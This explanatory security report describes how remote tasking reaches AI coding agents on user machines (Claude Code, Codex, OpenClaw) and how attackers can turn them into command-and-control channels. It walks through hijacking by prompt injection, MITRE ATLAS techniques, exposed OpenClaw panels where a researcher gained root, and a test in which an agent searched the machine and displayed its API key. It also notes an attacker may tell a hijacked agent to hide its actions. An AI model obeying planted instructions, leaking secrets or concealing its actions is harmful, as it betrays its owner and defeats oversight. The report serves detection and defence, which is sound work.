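# Remote command-and-control of AI agents on user machines: architecture, risks and detection

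## What does it mean to command an AI agent on someone's own computer?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and carries them out through tools until it finishes a task. Many agents run on endpoints, which are the computers and phones that people use, as opposed to servers. People can give these agents work from elsewhere, through a phone, a cloud service or a chat message. This is called remote tasking. Attackers can also send orders. An agent on a laptop already runs commands, opens files and reaches the internet with its user's permission, so an attacker who can direct it has little need to install anything else.

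*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that the word "agent" has no settled definition. Its working description is a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code fit this description well, and they are good examples because both companies have published accounts of how their agents work.

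### The agent loop

Usually, only part of a local agent runs on the user's machine. The language model runs on a provider's servers, while an ordinary program on the user's machine, which developers call the harness, sends messages to the model and acts on its replies. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this exchange for Codex using a harmless task, in which a developer asks the agent to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project.

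The program on the laptop first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the tools that the model may request, a description of the sandbox (the limits on the files, programs and network addresses a process can reach), the name of the current folder and, last, the developer's sentence. It sends the prompt to the model's server. The model can reply with a final message for the user or with a tool call, which is a request that the program perform one action. In Bolin's example, the model returns a tool call for a command that prints the README. The program runs that command on the laptop, appends the output to the prompt and sends the enlarged prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, reporting that the diagram is in place, and control returns to the developer.

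Codex sends the conversation so far with each request, so the server receives what the tools have read as well as what the developer typed. Long conversations are eventually condensed. Bolin notes that a single sentence from the user may set off hundreds of tool calls.

The model acts on the laptop only through the agent program, which runs with the user's own rights. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." The most familiar safeguard is an approval prompt, which asks for a person's consent before the agent acts. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command. But interactive terminal sessions now start by default in a mode where a classifier, an automated check, reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones, so a person watching the screen may never be asked for approval. Sandboxes also have gaps.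 The one Bolin describes covers Codex's own shell tool, but tools from MCP servers (add-ons that connect an agent to other software through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard) must enforce their own limits.

### Requests to the model and orders about the task

This set-up carries two easily confused kinds of traffic, model requests and orders. The agent program sends the model a request at every step to find out what to do next. An order gives the agent its overall task and may come only once. When the developer types the README request at the laptop, dozens of model requests may cross the network, but no separate order does. When the developer sends it from a phone, the order crosses the network too, and the model requests follow as before. Anthropic describes the loop as identical in every interface. Anthropic's *Data usage* likewise describes the same data flow for sessions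 steered from another device as for local ones, since all execution happens on the user's machine.

The two streams are easy to confuse partly because both can lead to the same company. *Claude Code Remote Control Keeps Your Agent Local*, a trade press article, reports that in Anthropic's remote-control feature, the process on the laptop registers with Anthropic's API (the interface through which programs use the company's service) and waits for connections. An observer who sees only encrypted connections from a laptop to an AI provider cannot easily tell whether they carry requests to the model or new tasks for the agent. Codex, however, lets its user choose which server answers the model requests, so an agent might receive its tasks through one company and use a model hosted elsewhere. Blocking access to the model stops the agent no matter who gave it the task, whereas blocking remote orders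 leaves it available to the person at the keyboard.

A deeper reason for the confusion is that the reply to a model request is also a remote instruction, since a server returns a command and the laptop runs it. By that description, every cloud-backed agent resembles a machine under outside control. But a tool call differs from an order because it serves a task somebody has already set. Whoever set the task commands the agent, and evidence of who that was is not always in the data stream where one would expect to find it.

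### The five parts of a command channel

Suppose the developer asks for the README diagram from a phone. The developer, acting through a signed-in account, is the source of orders. The message goes to a relay, a server to which both the phone and the laptop connect. OpenAI's *Remote connections* describes such a layer, which keeps a machine reachable from its owner's authorised devices without exposing it directly to the public internet. On the laptop, the message is received by a listener, a process that stays running and either holds a connection open or polls, meaning that it repeatedly checks the server for new work. The executor, here the agent program with its loop, does the job using the laptop's own files and credentials. A return path then carries results and questions back to the phone. OpenAI lists screenshots, terminal output, test results and approvals among the things sent this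 way. If the developer answers a question, the answer goes to the laptop as a further order.

One program can serve as more than one part, and the listener and the executor are often the same program. The division is still useful because an unauthorized person needs the same five parts to command the agent and may find most of them already in place.

### Command and control, and three arrangements

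Security workers have long called such a path a command-and-control channel, or C2 channel. A remote party, in their usage nearly always an attacker, uses it to send orders to software on a machine and get results back. *Command and Control*, a page in the non-profit MITRE's widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, defines the aim as communicating with compromised systems in order to control them. In the textbook case, the software is an implant, a malicious program placed on the machine to receive and carry out orders.

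The same page describes two techniques that predate AI agents. Attackers take over legitimate remote access tools, such as those support staff use to operate a colleague's desktop, because these tools give them the user's permissions and may already be on the organisation's approved list. Attackers also relay commands through popular web services, because machines on the network already communicate with those services and encryption hides the content. An AI agent could serve as the remote access tool, and an AI service could relay the commands.

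By MITRE's definition, the developer's phone and laptop do not form a C2 channel, although all five parts are present. The definition requires an adversary and a compromised system, and neither is visible in the machinery. It is the people at either end, and what they have agreed to, that distinguish the following arrangements:

| | Authorised remote tasking | Hijacked agent | Malware with an AI service as relay |
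|---|---|---|---|
| Source of orders | The owner, or someone the owner has authorised | An outsider | An outsider |
| Relay | A provider's server or the owner's own | Material the agent reads, or the owner's own channel | The AI service |
| Listener | The agent program | The agent program | The implant |
| Executor | The agent program | The agent program | The implant |
| Return path | Back through the relay to the owner's device | Any outward connection the agent's tools can make | Often the AI service again |

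In authorised remote tasking, the owner has knowingly agreed to the software, the channel and the task. On a work computer the owner and the user are different parties, and one party's consent does not count as the other's. According to Anthropic's *Continue local sessions from any device with Remote Control*, for example, the feature stays off on the company's Team and Enterprise plans until an administrator enables it. Consent to a task does not guarantee its outcome. The Frontier Model Forum counts among the risks of agents the harm they can cause by pursuing a benign request in a way the user never intended.

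The owner of a hijacked agent has agreed to the agent and its permissions but not to the order it is following. Attackers usually hijack an agent through prompt injection, placing text in material the agent reads so that the model follows it as if it were an instruction from the user. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate. David C traces the weakness to the way language models work. A model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in the prompt separates instructions from data. In the README example, the file's contents enter the same prompt as the developer's request, so anyone who can write to the file can add text to the prompt.

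In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) compares this with the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a whistle could pass for a command. Engineers fixed this in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel. David C doubts that current models can be fixed as completely, and proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone without its privileges can induce to misuse them.

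*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls it agent hijacking when such planted instructions cause an agent to take unintended, harmful actions. A successful injection creates a command channel only if the agent returns for further instructions. ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers this case in its entry *AI Agent* (AML.T0108), which begins: "Adversaries may abuse AI agents present on the victim's system for command and control." The attacker changes the agent's behaviour by prompt injection and then relies on the agent's own tools to fetch and execute commands. To keep control, the attacker may alter the agent's configuration or poison the stored context that the model uses.

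The attack deceives both the model, which treats a stranger's text as its user's instructions, and the owner, who sees a familiar program that appears to be working normally. MITRE adds that an attacker may instruct the agent not to report what it does. An outsider who steals the owner's login does not need prompt injection. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) notes elsewhere that stolen session cookies, the tokens that keep a browser signed in, can open an agent's control panel. The service then treats the intruder as the owner, and the intruder's orders reach the agent exactly as authorised ones do.

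Malware that uses an AI service as its relay needs no agent on the machine, and the owner has not agreed to any of it. An implant gets in by some other means, collects its commands from the AI service and carries them out itself, so the model need not choose any of the actions. This deceives the owner, the provider whose service carries the attacker's messages among its customers' traffic, and the network defenders who let that traffic through as legitimate. The matching entry in MITRE ATLAS is *AI Service API* (AML.T0096), which covers attackers who use an AI service's API to communicate with the victim's system. The attacker embeds commands, and often the results, in the service's normal traffic.

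The evidence is stronger for AI Service API than for AI Agent. In its July 2026 release, MITRE rates AI Service API as "Realized", its label for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents, and cites Microsoft's report on the SesameOp backdoor. It rates AI Agent as "Demonstrated", meaning the technique has worked in realistic trials. The AI Agent entry dates from 30 January 2026, ten days before Sundar (2026) announced MITRE's analysis of incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*.

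An attacker can also launch their own agent on the victim's machine, which MITRE lists separately as "Deploy AI Agent". This case does not fit neatly into the arrangements above, because the executor is an agent but the machine's owner never consented to its presence. In that respect it is closer to an implant than to a hijacked assistant.

### Why the difference matters for detection

Authorised tasking, a hijacked agent and malware that communicates through an AI service can all look the same on the network: a laptop exchanging encrypted data with a well-known AI company. Defenders need different evidence to identify each one. For authorised tasking, they need to know which account sent the order, from which device, and whether the organisation permits it. If an agent has been hijacked, those records may look normal, and a search for unknown software will find nothing because the agent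 is a genuine program that contacts its model anyway. Defenders can instead check what the agent had just read and whether the tool calls that followed fit the task its owner had set. Malware that uses an AI service may not involve an agent at all, in which case there are no agent transcripts to read, but defenders may be able to detect it by finding an unfamiliar process connecting to that service.

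The remedies also differ. Removing an implant removes the program that carries out the attacker's commands, but restarting a hijacked agent may not help if the attacker's instructions are in its configuration or stored context, because the model will read them again.

The way malware reaches an AI service can change where defenders find evidence of it. MITRE's *AI Service Web Interface* (AML.T0114), added in June 2026, covers malware that uses a public AI assistant through its web page instead of its API. If the assistant accepts anonymous visitors, there may be no key or account to monitor or revoke, so MITRE directs defenders towards automated browsers, the content of prompts and the AI provider's own records. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, has pages for this technique and for AI Agent and AI Service API, but none of them yet defines the artifacts, such as files, processes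 or network traffic, that a defender would examine.

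## How does a cloud service reach an agent on a laptop?

A phone cannot normally open a connection to a laptop. Home routers and company firewalls block most connections that begin outside the network, and a laptop's address changes as its owner moves around. One way around this is to open an inbound port, a numbered entry point where a program accepts connections, but anyone on the internet who finds the port can try to use it. Anthropic's Remote Control for Claude Code and OpenAI's remote connections for Codex use a relay instead. The laptop and phone each connect outward to the provider's relay, which passes messages between them, so the laptop needs no open inbound port.

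### Outbound connections and polling

Anthropic's *Remote Control*, the current documentation for the feature of that name, gives the fullest public description of such a connection. When a developer starts Remote Control, the Claude Code program on the laptop registers with Anthropic's API and begins polling for work. It makes only outbound HTTPS requests, the encrypted kind browsers use to load web pages. When the developer connects from a phone, Anthropic's server routes messages between the phone and the local session over a streaming connection, which stays open so that new messages don't have to wait for the next request.

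Firewalls permit this because the laptop opens the connection. They generally allow replies on connections opened from inside the network, and a command from the phone arrives in one of these replies.

OpenAI gives less detail about how Codex connects to its relay. *Work with Codex from anywhere* (OpenAI, 2026) says the relay keeps session state and context in sync wherever the user has signed in to ChatGPT, so it does more than forward messages. A Codex user can also work on another machine over SSH, an encrypted protocol for logging in to a remote computer. The phone still connects to the laptop or desktop running the Codex app, which passes the work on to the other machine. OpenAI tells users not to expose the Codex server program on a shared or public network, and to use a VPN if they can't reach the machine.

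With no open port, a stranger scanning the internet finds nothing to connect to. But the local program collects whatever the relay has for it, so the laptop's safety now depends on who can send messages through the relay. (A later section covers what happens when someone steals the owner's account.)

The arrangement also limits what a network administrator can do. Remote Control works only when Claude Code sends its model requests straight to Anthropic's API. It is unavailable to customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, or who send model requests through their own proxy. Model requests and remote commands therefore go to the same address, so a firewall rule that blocks it stops the agent altogether. However, model requests need only an API key or one of the long-lived tokens that Anthropic issues for automated use, while Remote Control needs a full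 sign-in through claude.ai.

### Sign-in and pairing

Once connected, a Claude Code session uses several short-lived credentials. Anthropic gives each a single purpose and its own expiry, so someone who copied one would gain one function for a limited time. Access to the developer's account matters more because, by default, any browser or Claude app signed in to it can open the session from a list, a web address or a QR code. Scanning the QR code saves typing but does not mark the phone as an approved device.

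Anthropic has since added Trusted Devices, an optional feature that requires a browser or phone to enrol before it can view or steer a session. The feature is in beta and off by default. A device can enrol only shortly after a full sign-in, and the user's sign-in must be no more than 18 hours old. The user can renew it with a fingerprint, face scan or passkey. The biometric check takes place on the device, so Anthropic receives no biometric data. In an organisation, sessions already running when an administrator turns on the requirement continue without it until they end.

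Codex pairs the phone with the computer during setup. On the computer, which OpenAI calls the host, the developer chooses to set up mobile access. The host displays a QR code, and scanning it opens ChatGPT on the phone. The developer confirms that both devices use the same ChatGPT account and workspace (an organisation's or individual's area within ChatGPT), then completes any multi-factor, single sign-on or passkey step that the account requires. The host then appears in the phone's list. In May 2026 this worked only from the Codex app on a Mac. By August, the controls were in the ChatGPT desktop app, under a setting for controlling "this Mac or PC", according to OpenAI's *Working on your phone*.

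Windows support arrived in late May, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for iOS and Android can now start Codex work on Windows*. General release followed on 25 June. It covered all ChatGPT plans, supported Mac and Windows hosts, and used one-to-one pairing by QR code, according to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's release notes for that day. Each combination of phone and host needs its own scan, according to Vaughan's *Codex Remote from Beta to GA*, so pairing with one computer gives the phone no access to the owner's others. Vaughan adds that connections made before 8 June had to be paired again.

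A server without a screen cannot show a QR code. OpenAI added manual pairing codes for these machines in July, according to release notes that NewReleases republished. Vaughan describes the codes as short-lived and single-use.

By default, Codex requires a signed-in account and pairing at the host, while Claude Code requires only the account unless someone turns on Trusted Devices. Scanning a code at the host helps keep out a remote thief who has only the password, because the thief cannot see the screen. Pairing is weaker evidence of the user's identity later on, because a paired phone can change hands. Ricouard (2026), in *Mastering Codex Remote for engineering*, a guide on OpenAI's developer blog, notes that users can lock Codex on the phone with Face ID or the device passcode, which helps in that case.

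### One message, step by step

Suppose again that a developer wants an architecture diagram in a project's README, and is using Claude Code in manual mode.

Before leaving the desk, the developer signs in through claude.ai, accepts a prompt to trust the project folder and starts Remote Control. The program registers with Anthropic and waits. The terminal shows a web address for the session and an indicator that the connection is up.

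On the train, the developer opens the Claude app, where the session appears with a computer icon and a green dot, and types the request. The phone sends it to Anthropic's server, which routes it to the laptop.

Claude Code on the laptop adds the sentence to the conversation, as if the developer had typed it there, and sends a model request back to Anthropic. The sentence passes through Anthropic's systems twice, first as a command to the laptop and then as part of the prompt to the model. The agent loop then runs on the laptop as usual, beginning with a tool call to read the README. The phone displays the conversation and tool activity as they happen but doesn't run any part of the loop.

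The model's next tool call edits the README, so Claude Code pauses and shows an approval prompt. The developer can answer it on the phone, and gets a push notification if that option is on. Permission prompts do not expire, so if the phone loses its connection, the agent waits until somebody answers. Some other dialogs that Claude Code forwards to the phone close after five minutes by default, and the program then continues with the option that takes no action.

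When the developer approves the edit, the approval travels back through the relay and the laptop makes the change, which completes the task. If the project uses Git, a system for tracking changes to files, the app can show which lines changed. A colleague at the laptop could have typed into the same conversation at any point, because the terminal, browser and phone all stay connected to it.

A phone user can do slightly less than someone at the keyboard. At the terminal, a developer can mark a line to run as a shell command without involving the model. When the same line comes from the phone, Anthropic passes it to the model as an ordinary message, so a remote user must ask the model to run commands. A phone user can also switch models and change some settings, but managing plugins requires the terminal.

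A message to Codex follows much the same route. The approval requests that reach the phone cover commands, file changes, network access and connected tools. Ricouard explains that, depending on the request, the user can approve once, for the current chat or more broadly. A broad approval lets the agent repeat an action without asking again. Ricouard recommends the narrowest approval that keeps the work moving.

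Ricouard also distinguishes two ways of sending a second message while Codex is busy. A queued message waits until Codex finishes its current response. A steering message changes the work in progress, for instance by telling Codex to stop investigating one part of a program and look at another. Anyone reconstructing a session needs both kinds of message, because the original instruction may not explain the tool calls that came after a steering message.

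### What stays on the laptop and what crosses the relay

Both companies' agents run on the user's machine, with the tools, MCP servers and project settings that the user installed. Information about the work still leaves the machine, and Anthropic has changed how it describes this. In May 2026 it wrote that Claude keeps running locally, "so nothing moves to the cloud". In its current documentation, Anthropic says only that code execution and file access stay local. While Remote Control is connected, Anthropic's servers store the session transcript, including the user's messages, Claude's responses and tool activity, according to the same documentation. The stored transcript keeps devices synchronized and lets a session resume after a network failure.

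The newer wording is more accurate, because a transcript of tool activity can include text from files the agent opened. Anthropic's practice may not have changed with it. According to the May documentation, organisations with certain data-retention or compliance settings already could not use the feature, which suggests that the service was storing something then. Today, organisations with a zero-data-retention agreement or with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA (the American health-privacy law) cannot enable Remote Control.

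The phone also receives file names through the relay, because it can complete file paths from the laptop's project as the user types. Automatically generated session titles, which also cross the relay, begin with the laptop's network name unless the user sets another prefix. In the other direction, the relay carries photos and files that the user attaches on the phone. Claude Code downloads the files to the laptop, so the channel can be used to put new files on the machine as well as to send instructions.

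OpenAI similarly keeps files, credentials, permissions and local setup on the host and sends updates on the work to the phone. But OpenAI notes that websites and desktop apps where the host is signed in are available during remote work, so a remote user can benefit from the host's credentials without seeing them. For example, a phone user can tell the agent to post to a company's issue tracker. This may be why OpenAI warns users to pair only devices they own and trust, as reported in MacRumors' *OpenAI Brings Codex Remote Access to ChatGPT Mobile App* (2026).

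### Can the provider read the traffic?

Anthropic encrypts Remote Control traffic with TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, as it does any other Claude Code traffic. TLS protects messages between the phone and Anthropic's servers, and between those servers and the laptop. It does not hide them from Anthropic, whose servers route the messages and keep the transcript.

End-to-end encryption would hide messages from the relay as well, since only the two ends would hold the keys. OpenAI added it to part of Codex in June 2026. Vaughan (2026), in *Noise Protocol Relay Channels in Codex CLI v0.141*, quotes the release note: "Remote executors now use authenticated, end-to-end encrypted Noise relay channels." Noise is a published framework for building encrypted channels. OpenAI uses "remote executor" to mean a program that runs commands on one machine for an agent loop on another.

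OpenAI explained the mechanism in a note attached to a code change on 15 June. When the executor starts, it creates a cryptographic identity and registers the public key. The program running the agent loop creates its own identity for each connection and fetches a fresh record from the registry before it connects. The executor's side checks that program's key before the handshake is complete, and command traffic begins only after the handshake. Both sides send this traffic as encrypted streams over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open and carries messages both ways.

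Vaughan goes further, describing the whole route from phone to laptop as end-to-end encrypted, with prompts, code changes and approvals unreadable to OpenAI's relay. The release note and the code change do not establish this, because they concern the connection between an agent loop and its executor, whereas a phone connects to the host's Codex app. Vaughan also concludes that a user's code never passes through OpenAI's infrastructure in readable form. That is wrong for anyone using a model that OpenAI hosts, because the model requests include the code that the agent has read. Encrypting the relay would protect the code from someone who broke into the relay, but not from the company that runs the model.

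### Sessions, time-outs and sandboxing

How long a laptop stays open to remote commands depends on how its owner started the agent. An ordinary interactive session of Claude Code can have one remote session attached. Server mode, which is meant for remote use, waits for connections and by default serves up to 32 sessions at once, according to Anthropic's May documentation. These sessions share one folder unless the user changes the setting, so two sessions editing the same file can interfere with each other.

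Sandboxing matters most in server mode, because sessions can begin when nobody is at the machine. In May, server mode had a sandbox switch that was off by default. Users still have to turn sandboxing on themselves, but the current documentation describes doing this in a settings file instead. Without sandboxing, a session started from a phone has the same access to the laptop as the developer's own account, and approval prompts or automatic checks are the main restraint.

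The documented time-outs are mostly about lost connections:

- If the laptop is awake but has no network, server mode gives up after roughly ten minutes and the program exits. In May the same limit applied to every session. An interactive session now keeps trying for as long as the outage lasts.
- After a developer stops a server, its sessions can be brought back for about four hours.
- An interactive session disconnects if it fails to reach the Remote Control server for about 30 minutes.
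- If the laptop goes to sleep, Claude Code reconnects when it wakes.

None of these restricts how long an agent can work, and a lost connection does not necessarily stop it. Anthropic cautions that when a browser reports that Remote Control has disconnected, the user cannot tell from the message whether Claude is still working on the computer. Closing the phone app may not stop the task either.

A developer normally starts Remote Control by hand, but can set it to connect whenever an interactive session starts. An organisation's administrator can make automatic connection the default. Anthropic lets a project's own settings turn automatic connection off, but not on. Otherwise, a shared code repository could enable remote access for everyone who opened it.

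Users can reach Codex remotely only while the host computer is awake, online and running the app. OpenAI offers a setting that keeps a Mac awake and suggests a dedicated, always-on Mac for longer work. A Mac laptop with its lid closed needs mains power and an external display to stay available. These requirements encourage people to leave their machines running and connected for convenience, so commands can reach them for longer.

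### Operating a locked Mac

Even when a computer is awake, a locked screen ordinarily stops anyone from using its desktop apps. In May 2026 OpenAI began allowing Codex to use apps on a locked Mac. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) describes tasks sent from a phone that operate apps while the Mac's screen is off and locked. A picture OpenAI published shows a lock-screen notice that Codex is using the Mac, with a prompt to press a key or click to unlock it.

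The exception is part of a feature called computer use, in which Codex looks at the screen and then clicks and types. According to OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the user must first install a plugin and grant two macOS permissions, one to record the screen and one to control apps. Locked use is an additional option that is off by default. Enabling it installs an authorization plug-in, which takes part in unlocking macOS.

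When a remote task needs an app on the locked Mac, Codex checks that the unlock attempt belongs to an active and trusted computer-use turn. If it does, the Mac unlocks briefly while Codex covers every display. If Codex detects the keyboard or pointer in use, it locks the Mac and does not automatically unlock it again until a person has unlocked it by hand. According to OpenAI, other apps and local programs cannot unlock the Mac this way.

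When Codex controls apps through computer use, it cannot operate terminal apps or itself, because doing so could bypass its security rules. It also cannot authenticate as an administrator or approve macOS privacy and security prompts. It asks before using each app, but the user can choose to always allow an app, which lets Codex use it in later tasks without asking.

The locked feature makes OpenAI's own advice harder to follow. OpenAI recommends that users stay present for tasks involving accounts, payments or credentials, and avoid tasks that need secrets unless they can approve each step. Someone who has locked the Mac and left can approve steps from a phone, but cannot watch the screen as closely or take over the mouse. Websites may also treat the agent's clicks as the account holder's own.

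Because of this feature, investigators can no longer treat desktop activity on a locked Mac as proof of an intrusion. At launch, computer use was unavailable in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. 9to5Mac reports that computer use reached Windows later in May, but locked use, as OpenAI describes it, depends on a component specific to macOS.

### Other ways to start the work

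Remote Control is one of several ways to give Claude Code a task from elsewhere, only some of which involve the laptop. Anthropic compares them in its documentation.

| Trigger | What starts the work | Where Claude runs | What the user sets up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Control | A message to a running session, from a browser or the Claude app | The user's machine | Remote Control, started on that machine |
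| Dispatch | A task sent from the Claude mobile app | The user's machine, through the Desktop app | Pairing between the mobile and Desktop apps |
| Channels | An event from a chat app such as Telegram or Discord, or from the user's own server | The user's machine, in the command-line program | A channel plugin |
| Slack | A mention of Claude in a team channel | Anthropic's cloud | The Slack app, with cloud sessions enabled |
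| Scheduled tasks | A set time | The user's machine or the cloud | A schedule |

A chat message can therefore start work either in the cloud or on the laptop. A request to Claude in Slack starts work in the cloud, and the sender's laptop may have no record of that work. A Telegram message through Channels can trigger commands on the laptop itself. Dispatch and Remote Control both use the Claude app, but Dispatch can open a new session on the computer, whereas Remote Control usually joins one that is already running.

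The user writes the instruction for a scheduled task once, and the agent may act on it days later. An investigator will therefore not find an incoming message just before a local scheduled task began.

The sender can also be a program or another agent. Anthropic suggests using Channels to react to events that another program reports, such as a failed software test. Claude sessions can message each other, and a feature called cross-session messaging uses the Remote Control connection to carry messages between a user's own sessions on different machines. A cloud project can also use Remote Control to run part of its work on the user's computer when the user asks. In both of these cases, the laptop receives the task from another agent, so finding out whether a person authorised it requires tracing it back through that agent's session.

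## What changes when users run the control service themselves?

Anthropic and OpenAI run the relays that carry messages from a phone to Claude Code or Codex, and the sign-in systems that control who may use them. People who use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that takes orders through chat apps, run the equivalent service on their own computers. In an example from *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026), the agent watches a mailbox for security notices from suppliers and sends a Telegram message when one concerns a product its owner runs.

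The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger launched the project as Clawdbot in November 2025. It became very popular in late January 2026, and within days Steinberger renamed it twice, first to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw, according to Beardslee's *OpenClaw Threat Intelligence Report* (2026). Researchers scanning the internet used the older names to recognise outdated copies.

### The gateway

OpenClaw is built around a gateway, a program that runs continuously on the owner's computer or a rented server. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, one gateway on each machine holds the connections to all messaging services, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage. Control programs and other devices connect to the gateway by WebSocket.

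Every program that connects this way declares a role and a scope, as OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol* explains. Operators are programs for directing the agent, such as the Mac app, the command-line tool and the browser control panel. Nodes are devices whose features the agent can use. A phone, for example, might provide its camera, location and screen recording. The scope determines which of the gateway's functions a program may use. Those functions cover nearly everything, including chats, stored sessions, approvals and the choice of model, so an operator with a broad scope controls the agent.

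Suppose the developer from the earlier example sends OpenClaw a Telegram message asking for the README diagram. Telegram acts as the relay and the gateway as the listener. The agent works through its usual loop, and the gateway sends the result back to the same chat. If the developer uses the browser control panel instead, the browser connects to the gateway with no relay company in between. If the browser is in another location, the owner has to provide a network route to the gateway.

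By default, the gateway in an ordinary installation listens only on the loopback address, which programs on the same machine can reach but other computers cannot, according to OpenClaw's *Security*. But the container image, a packaged copy that runs in its own isolated environment, accepts outside connections by default, and OpenClaw tells owners to pair it with authentication. For remote access, a VPN that admits only the owner's devices is preferable, with an SSH tunnel as the fallback.

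The gateway also checks who is connecting. The owner must approve each new device, and the gateway then issues it a token for later connections. A program on the same machine can be approved automatically, but it must still meet the gateway's other authentication rules. Attackers could exploit this greater trust in local connections.

### Working without a new message

The gateway contains a scheduler, so the agent can start work without anyone messaging it. According to OpenClaw's spring 2026 documentation, *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)*, the owner sets a time and an instruction, and the gateway saves both so that they survive a restart. At the set time, the gateway wakes the agent. The job can run in the agent's main conversation, where the model has the earlier conversation as context, or in a separate session. The result goes to a chat, to another web service or nowhere.

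Alongside these jobs, the agent had a "heartbeat", which OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* defines as a periodic turn, normally every 30 minutes, in which the model can raise anything that needs attention. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the project has since turned heartbeats into ordinary scheduled jobs. Setup now creates one job called "Proactive check", which also runs every 30 minutes unless the provider supplies a different interval. It waits until the agent is idle and reports to the owner by direct message. The owner can edit the job or permanently delete it.

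An agent set up this way contacts its model, and may use its tools, day and night. SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* advises security teams to watch for scheduled commands and activity at unusual hours. These are familiar signs of an implant, but an OpenClaw agent that is working normally also produces both. The owner may not notice the activity, because a check that finds nothing to report can finish without sending a message.

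Each job can also have private notes, which OpenClaw includes in the prompt when the job runs. The agent can rewrite them during a run, so text it saves in one run can influence what it does in the next. SecurityScorecard lists scheduled jobs and heartbeats among the features an intruder could use to keep access.

The agent can start at a scheduled time, when another program sends the gateway a web request, or when new mail arrives in a Gmail inbox, according to *Automations*, OpenClaw's current guide to the scheduler. Because strangers can send mail, OpenClaw recommends using a restricted reader to process it.

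### What the owner takes on

Anthropic and OpenAI can each fix a fault in their own relay once for all users, but each OpenClaw owner has to install the fix. The owner also decides where the gateway listens, chooses its password, approves devices and protects the machine it runs on. OpenClaw includes a security audit that checks for risky settings, but the owner must run it and act on the findings.

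OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes each gateway as designed for one person, or for a team whose members trust one another. Everyone who can message an agent that has tools shares its power to use them, and anyone who can edit the gateway's settings on its host counts as a trusted operator. The project does not treat either fact as a vulnerability. An organisation whose users do not trust one another needs separate gateways, ideally on separate machines.

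Commands on the host also run without approval prompts by default. OpenClaw says this is intentional because it assumes only the trusted owner gives commands. According to its blog, the project has since added an optional mode that checks commands against a policy and reviews some of those the policy doesn't cover. Under the default settings, though, an outsider who gets operator access to the gateway can run programs on the computer almost as freely as its owner.

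OpenClaw says most failures happen because "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked," which is simpler than a software exploit. It therefore advises owners to decide first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and to assume that someone will manipulate the model. On most chat services, a stranger who writes to the agent gets a pairing code, and the agent does not process the message.

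OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, added sessions that several people can share. An owner can let a colleague read a session, suggest changes or take part directly. Pogorelec reports the project's warning that these controls are not a security boundary.

In return for this work, the owner keeps the session records, which Anthropic's servers would store during Remote Control. But the model provider still receives every message, even in OpenClaw's incognito mode, which doesn't save the normal transcript to disk. Someone who uses a gateway run by a friend or employer has even less privacy, because the operator can watch the work live.

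### Hundreds of open control panels

MITRE (2026) describes a case, dated 25 January 2026 and catalogued as AML.CS0048, in which a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces that owners had left exposed on the public internet. Through them the researcher could read OpenClaw's configuration file, which held credentials for various connected applications. The researcher then typed requests into the chat interface, used the agent's skills (add-ons that extend what it can do) and gained root access (full administrative rights) inside the container where the agent ran. The researcher did not need prompt injection, because the control panel accepted the researcher's commands as it would the owner's.

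Losing the credentials was arguably worse than losing root access inside the container, which does not automatically give an intruder control of the whole computer. An intruder can use many kinds of passwords and keys from another machine, and shutting down the gateway does not cancel them.

In *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz tested an installation belonging to Bitsight, the security company where Cruz works. Cruz asked the agent for its configuration file and found no key for the Anthropic model in it. When Cruz asked for the key itself, the agent ran a series of commands to search the machine, found the key and displayed it. Keeping a secret out of the configuration file therefore offers little protection if the agent can search the rest of the machine.

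Cruz also explains that people put such a powerful program on the internet because they want to reach their assistant from anywhere and setting up a VPN takes effort. They rent a cheap server and open the gateway to outside connections. The control panel then blocks unencrypted remote connections, and frustrated owners look for a way round the error.

Some users turn off the device identity check. Others install a reverse proxy, a program that accepts visitors from the internet and forwards their requests to a service on the same machine. If the proxy is badly configured, every visitor appears local to the gateway behind it. Cruz warns that this can leave the agent open to anyone, with no authentication.

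### How many gateways were exposed?

Within two weeks, published counts of exposed instances grew from hundreds to tens of thousands. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found more than 21,000 by 31 January, according to a statement quoted in eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*. Bitsight counted more than 30,000, and SecurityScorecard reported 42,900 addresses in 82 countries.

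Bitsight's figure is the number of distinct OpenClaw instances it saw at least once in daily scans of the whole internet from 27 January to 8 February. The number online at any one moment was probably lower, because a server that ran for only part of that period still counts. The scans covered only OpenClaw's default port, so the figure excludes gateways on other ports.

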